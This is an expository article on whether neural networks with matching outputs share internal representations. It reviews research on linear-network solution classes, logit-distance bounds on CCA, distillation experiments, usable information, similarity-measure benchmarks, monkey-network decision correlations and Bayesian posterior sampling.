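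Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, and few choices of Q would then leave the outputs unchanged. The rescaling in this example still leaves them unchanged with the most common such function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### What ties a representation to the task

A and B are two of infinitely many networks that compute the same sum. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes all the weights that minimise the training error of a two-layer linear network, and identifies three narrower classes within this general one. In the table, "size" means the sum of squares.

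| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | size of the combined map W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | size of the hidden activations and output weights | fixed, apart from rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | size of all the weights | fixed, apart from rotation and reflection |

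Braun and colleagues showed how much hidden representations can vary within the general class by choosing weights that arranged the representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant. The network still placed every item correctly in the hierarchy it had learned.

In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine how similar the representations of any two items are, so two networks of the same class trained on the same data have a linear CKA of 1. The networks with the smallest weights that compute x₁ + x₂ have hidden neurons that depend only on the sum. They therefore represent items 2 and 3 identically, whereas networks A and B represent them differently even though the task doesn't require it.

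Braun and colleagues asked what would favour such task-specific representations. Good performance on new data does not favour them, because it depends only on the combined map W₂W₁. Robustness to input noise favours least-squares solutions, whose representations are still almost arbitrary. Robustness to weight noise does favour task-specific representations. An error in an output weight is multiplied by the activation it acts on, and an error in an input weight is multiplied by the output weights that follow, so large activations and large output weights both amplify the noise. With the noise scaled as in their theorem, only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error.

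In the example, this noise adds an expected squared error proportional to the average squared length of the hidden activations plus that of the output weights, apart from a constant shared by all these networks. The sum is 11.1 for both A and B, but 2.8 for the smallest-weight network. Small errors in the weights therefore increase the error of A and B about four times as much, although all three networks respond identically to noisy inputs.

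Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels on the training set stayed the same, though its exact outputs were free to change. The researchers also altered networks in ways that preserved every output exactly, for instance by adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero. Such neurons have no effect until noise makes those weights nonzero, and the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights were noisy.

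These results show which solutions exist, but not which ones training will reach. Training often favours small weights, either through an explicit penalty or because the weights start small. That may be why Kornblith and colleagues could match nearly every layer across random seeds using CKA. If so, the evidence that the networks have similar representations comes partly from how they were trained, and their matching outputs alone would not have been enough to show it.

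### When probabilities determine the last hidden layer

The outputs in the linear example were single numbers. A classifier or language model produces a probability for every label, which can reveal much more. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied networks that calculate these probabilities from the last hidden representation f(x) and a vector g(y) for each label:

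p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Many classifiers and most language models have this form. Comparing any label y with a reference label y₀ gives

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)].

Each comparison is a linear equation in the unknown f(x). If the representation has two dimensions, three labels give two equations, which are enough to solve for f(x) if the label vectors are known. The probabilities alone don't determine the label vectors, so they determine f(x) only up to an invertible linear map. Two networks with exactly the same probabilities must therefore have last hidden layers that are linear transformations of each other.

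The theorem applies only to networks whose last hidden layers have the same width. It also requires diversity, meaning that the representations and the differences between label vectors must each span every dimension of that layer. The linear example violates this condition because its single output cannot determine the values of two hidden neurons. The theorem is largely compatible with the findings of Braun and colleagues, because much of the freedom they found lies in directions that the output layer ignores or cancels, which the diversity condition rules out. The rest consists of invertible linear changes, which Nielsen and colleagues do not count as differences. By their standard, A and B have equivalent representations, despite a CKA of 0.22.

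Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so it matters what happens when the probabilities are only close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each label, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two networks' probabilities, then averages the results using the first network's probabilities as weights. Labels to which the first network gives very low probability therefore count for little.

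Suppose that two networks classify the same photograph of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Second network | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The KL divergence is only about 0.002, but the first network gives "dog" nine times the probability of "truck", and the second does the reverse. A factor of nine has the same effect in the equations for f(x) whether the probabilities are large or tiny, so the two representations may be quite different.

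Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can have nearly identical outputs on every input but dissimilar internal representations. Their construction gives each label its own cluster of representations and arranges the clusters in a different order in the second network. Lengthening the label vectors makes both networks more confident in the same labels without changing the representations. In a numerical version, the KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA between the representations never exceeded 0.001.

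This is the accuracy problem again. Confident, accurate classifiers have nearly the same probabilities, and what distinguishes their representations is in the small remainder.

Trained networks can have the same kind of rearrangement. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions in the last hidden layer. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another it lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of 0.55. This is evidence that equally good networks can differ inside, but their KL divergence was about 1.1, which is not small, so the pair is little evidence about networks whose probabilities nearly match. Two dimensions are also very few for ten categories.

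### Matching logits instead of probabilities

The remedy is to measure closeness in a way that is sensitive to differences in small probabilities. In 2025 Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on how much differences in log-probability vary, and proved that a small value guarantees similar representations. On a simple artificial task, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. The distance between the CIFAR-10 networks was far too large for the proof to guarantee any similarity.

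A simpler distance followed in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Logits are the numbers f(x) · g(y), before the network turns them into probabilities. After shifting each network's logits for an input to average zero, the squared logit distance d² is the sum of the squared differences over all labels, averaged over inputs. For the cat photograph it is 9.7. The paper proves that

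mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ),

where m is the number of dimensions in the last hidden layer and μ is the m-th largest variance of the first network's logits along their principal directions. With ten dimensions, a μ of 1 and a d² of 0.5, the mean CCA must be at least 0.95. If some direction of the representation barely affects the logits, μ is close to zero and the guarantee disappears.

KL divergence also gives an upper bound on the logit distance, but only if no label's probability falls below some minimum τ. The bound on d² is 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. If τ is 0.001, that factor is about 190,000, so the KL divergence would have to be tiny to guarantee that the logits are close.

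The practical test was distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On an artificial task with seven labels, students trained to minimise KL divergence and students trained to match logits all reached 99.9% accuracy, the same as their teachers. But mean CCA with the teachers was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On CIFAR-100, mean CCA was about 0.52 for the KL students and 0.77 for the logit students, with accuracies of 48% and 49%.

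The difference also affected what linear classifiers could recover from the representations. In a set of artificial bird images, each image had one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. Linear classifiers could identify the attribute from the teachers' representations, but they did only slightly better than chance on those of the KL students. On the better group of logit students, they were 17 percentage points less accurate than on the teachers.

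These experiments don't fully separate the two ways of measuring closeness. On the artificial task and the bird images, the logit students also had a smaller KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained to minimise it. Part of the logit students' advantage may therefore come from imitating the teacher more closely overall. The KL students are still good evidence that a student can match its teacher's accuracy without reproducing its representation.

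### Similarity as shared information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict the linear example, in which A and the network that subtracts have identical representations but unrelated outputs.

This is because they define both terms by information. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. The answer to any task that depends only on the input is itself information about the input, so representational similarity implies functional similarity. Information determines what a perfect output layer *could* predict from each representation.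 A and the subtracting network have the same hidden layer, so a new output layer could make either of them add or subtract.

Networks that are functionally similar on a task can still have different internal representations, because the task may use only part of the input. For example, two networks can separate cats from dogs equally well while only one of them retains the colour of the background.

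Stitching is one way to test functional similarity. It feeds one network's hidden layer into the remaining layers of another through a small trained connection. Good accuracy after stitching implies that the first network's layer contains the information the second network needs. Almudévar and Ortega show that stitching must work in both directions to establish functional similarity. An early layer can always replace a later layer of the same network, since the layers between them supply the connection, but the later layer may have discarded information that the early one still has.

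This definition is very permissive if the connection can be arbitrarily complex. A photograph and a reversibly scrambled copy contain the same information, although a network would have to process them very differently. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also measure *usable* information, which is the information a chosen family of predictors can extract. A and B are equivalent for predictors that can apply any linear map, but not for predictors that can only rotate the activations.

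The three accounts are compatible once their definitions are side by side:

| Account | Same function | Same representation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | same map from inputs to outputs | same similarities between items | neither implies the other |
| Nielsen and colleagues | same probability for every label | last hidden layers related by an invertible linear map | exact equality implies similarity under diversity, but a small KL divergence does not |
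| Almudévar and Ortega | same information about the answer | same information about the input | similar representations imply similar function, but not the reverse |

### Testing representation measures against behaviour

Existence proofs don't show how closely representations and behaviour are linked in ordinary trained networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) checked whether networks whose representations differ more also behave more differently. It tested the similarity measures CKA, orthogonal Procrustes and PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

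Ding and colleagues began with two simple tests on BERT, a language model. First, a good measure should give a small distance between the same layer in two networks trained from different random seeds. PWCCA failed this test because it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Second, a good measure should detect the loss of important information. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between seeds. The CKA distance passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier that judged sentiment from the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. The PWCCA distance passed the threshold after about 55% of the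 components were deleted, and the Procrustes distance after about 85%.

Their main benchmark uses the most accurate representation in a collection as a reference. For each of the others, it records the distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, then calculates the rank correlation between the two. A value of 1 means that greater distance always goes with a greater difference in accuracy.

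| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | judging sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentences designed to defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
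| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed of an image classifier | corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not calculated |

The high correlations in the first two rows come from large differences between early and late layers or between intact and damaged ones. The 100 models in the third row all started from the same pretrained network and did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues calculated the distances from ordinary sentences only, so this difference in behaviour showed up in the models' representations of those sentences but not in their accuracy on them.

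The last three rows are closest to the usual comparison, between networks trained from scratch with different seeds, and the measures were almost useless in those rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that the differences in accuracy within these sets may have been too small for the measures to detect. The benchmark is also limited because it compares accuracies rather than individual answers, which can differ widely between equally accurate networks.

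The *ReSi* benchmark evaluates measures of representational similarity. One of its tests compares representational similarity with differences between the networks' individual predictions. Others use networks deliberately trained to differ, for example by learning from random labels or from a shortcut. No single measure did best across the image, language and graph networks, so a finding that two networks are alike inside may depend on which measure the researcher chose.

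### Comparing decisions decoded from representations

Most measures of representational similarity count every feature, including those irrelevant to the task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) introduces a measure that keeps only the features that help with a particular decision.

For two categories, such as cats and dogs, the method reduces each network's activations to 25 dimensions and finds the direction that best separates the categories. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which indicates how cat-like or dog-like the image is in the network's representation. The method then correlates the two networks' decision variables across the images of one category. It repeats this for each category in every pair and averages the results.

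Computing each correlation within a single category removes the main accuracy bias. All images in a category have the same correct answer, so two accurate networks cannot get a high correlation merely because both separate cats from dogs. This corresponds to V being zero in the house-price example. Item difficulty remains a source of bias, since any network may produce a lower "cat" output for a half-hidden cat.

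Noise lowers the correlation, especially in brain recordings. To correct for this, the researchers split each observer's neurons in half and divide the correlation between observers by the typical correlation between halves of the same observer. If halves from different observers correlate at 0.3 and halves from the same observer correlate at 0.6, the corrected value is 0.5.

Qian and colleagues applied the method to 3,200 images in eight categories, using recordings from two visual areas in two macaque monkeys. The monkeys' decision variables had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. Networks trained on larger collections had an average correlation of 0.24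 with the monkeys. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, averaged 0.27 with the monkeys but 0.69 with one another.

Different networks were about as similar to one another as the two monkeys were. This seems to conflict with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that networks share far more errors with one another than people do. Qian and colleagues re-examined data from that line of work on responses to images showing only the edges of objects. The original method combined the networks' probabilities for many ImageNet categories into 16 broad ones, which made the networks choose some categories far too often. Sharing such a preference raises networks' error consistency. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on the networks' activations, error consistency fell to levels in line with their own results.

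Some of the earlier similarity in outputs therefore came from the last step, which turned probabilities into answers. This similarity in behaviour would matter to anyone using the answers, but it was weaker evidence that the networks represented the images alike.

Decision variable correlation has the opposite limitation. It measures what an observer could decide from a representation, but an animal or network might use the same representation differently. The monkeys only looked at the images, and the researchers derived the "decisions" from a classifier they fitted afterwards. The results for monkeys also depend on two animals and 100 recorded neurons in each.

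### Bayesian sampling: agreement in outputs, disagreement in weights

A dispute about Bayesian neural networks raises the same issue for weights. Mingard and colleagues estimated the Bayesian posterior probabilities of functions, but the posterior also assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tried to sample weights from the posterior using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method moves through the possible weights in a chain of steps that should visit each region in proportion to its probability if the chain runs long enough.

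Researchers check whether a chain has run long enough by starting several and comparing them. A statistic called R̂ (R-hat) compares the variance of the pooled chains with the average variance within individual chains. It is near 1 when the chains are exploring similar ranges and large when they are stuck in different places.

Whether two networks appear to work the same way can depend on whether researchers compare their outputs or their weights. For example, a network that computes v × tanh(wx) gives the same output when the signs of both v and w are reversed, because tanh changes sign when its input does. If one sampling chain stays near v = w = 1 and another stays near v = w = −1, their outputs match but their weights have opposite signs. If w has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each chain, its variance across the two chains combined is about 100 times its variance within either one.

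Izmailov and colleagues calculated R̂ for the predicted probabilities and the weights. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. R̂ was also low for most weights but very large for some, and they acknowledged that the chains failed to mix in some directions.

In the forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argued that the chains had therefore not sampled the posterior. A simple function may have a high posterior probability because very many weight settings produce it. Chains that jump between regions without spending long enough in the large ones would sample such functions too rarely, even if the chains' outputs were similar. Bushnaq thought this could explain why the sampled networks did worse on new data than ordinarily trained ones, but that premise is mostly wrong.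 Izmailov and colleagues reported that the sampled networks did better on standard test data, and worse only when the data were corrupted or otherwise shifted.

The concern about sampling is stronger than the argument about performance. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical software Stan, users pointed out that 1.1 is a lenient threshold, since current advice is 1.01. Matthew Hoffman, who co-wrote the paper, replied that he was not sure anyone had obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of such a network.

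Poor mixing in the weights would be harmless if the chains differed only in the order or signs of their neurons, because the functions would be the same. Hoffman noted that such differences could not fully explain the poor mixing, since some outputs also differed between chains. Perfect agreement in outputs would not have shown that the poor mixing was harmless either, because several chains can agree when they all miss the same region.

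### What outputs can establish

If two networks give different outputs for the same input, they differ inside, if only in the output layer. The best-supported way to infer that they are alike inside is to compare the probabilities they give to enough labels to cover every dimension of the last hidden layer. If these probabilities match exactly, the networks meet the diversity condition, and their last hidden layers have the same width, then those layers are linearly equivalent on the inputs tested. If the logits are only close, the layers are approximately linearly equivalent, provided that every direction in them has a substantial effect on the logits.

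Agreement on labels does not support either conclusion, and a small KL divergence adds little evidence when the networks are accurate. Someone who sees only a commercial model's chosen answers therefore cannot infer its representations this way, however many questions they ask.

Knowing how networks were trained can provide some evidence of whether they work the same way inside. In linear networks, having the same training data and the smallest possible weights determines the similarities between items. No comparable theorem yet covers the earlier layers of ordinary deep networks. Nielsen and colleagues call this an open problem, so any claim about those layers has to rest on examining them directly.
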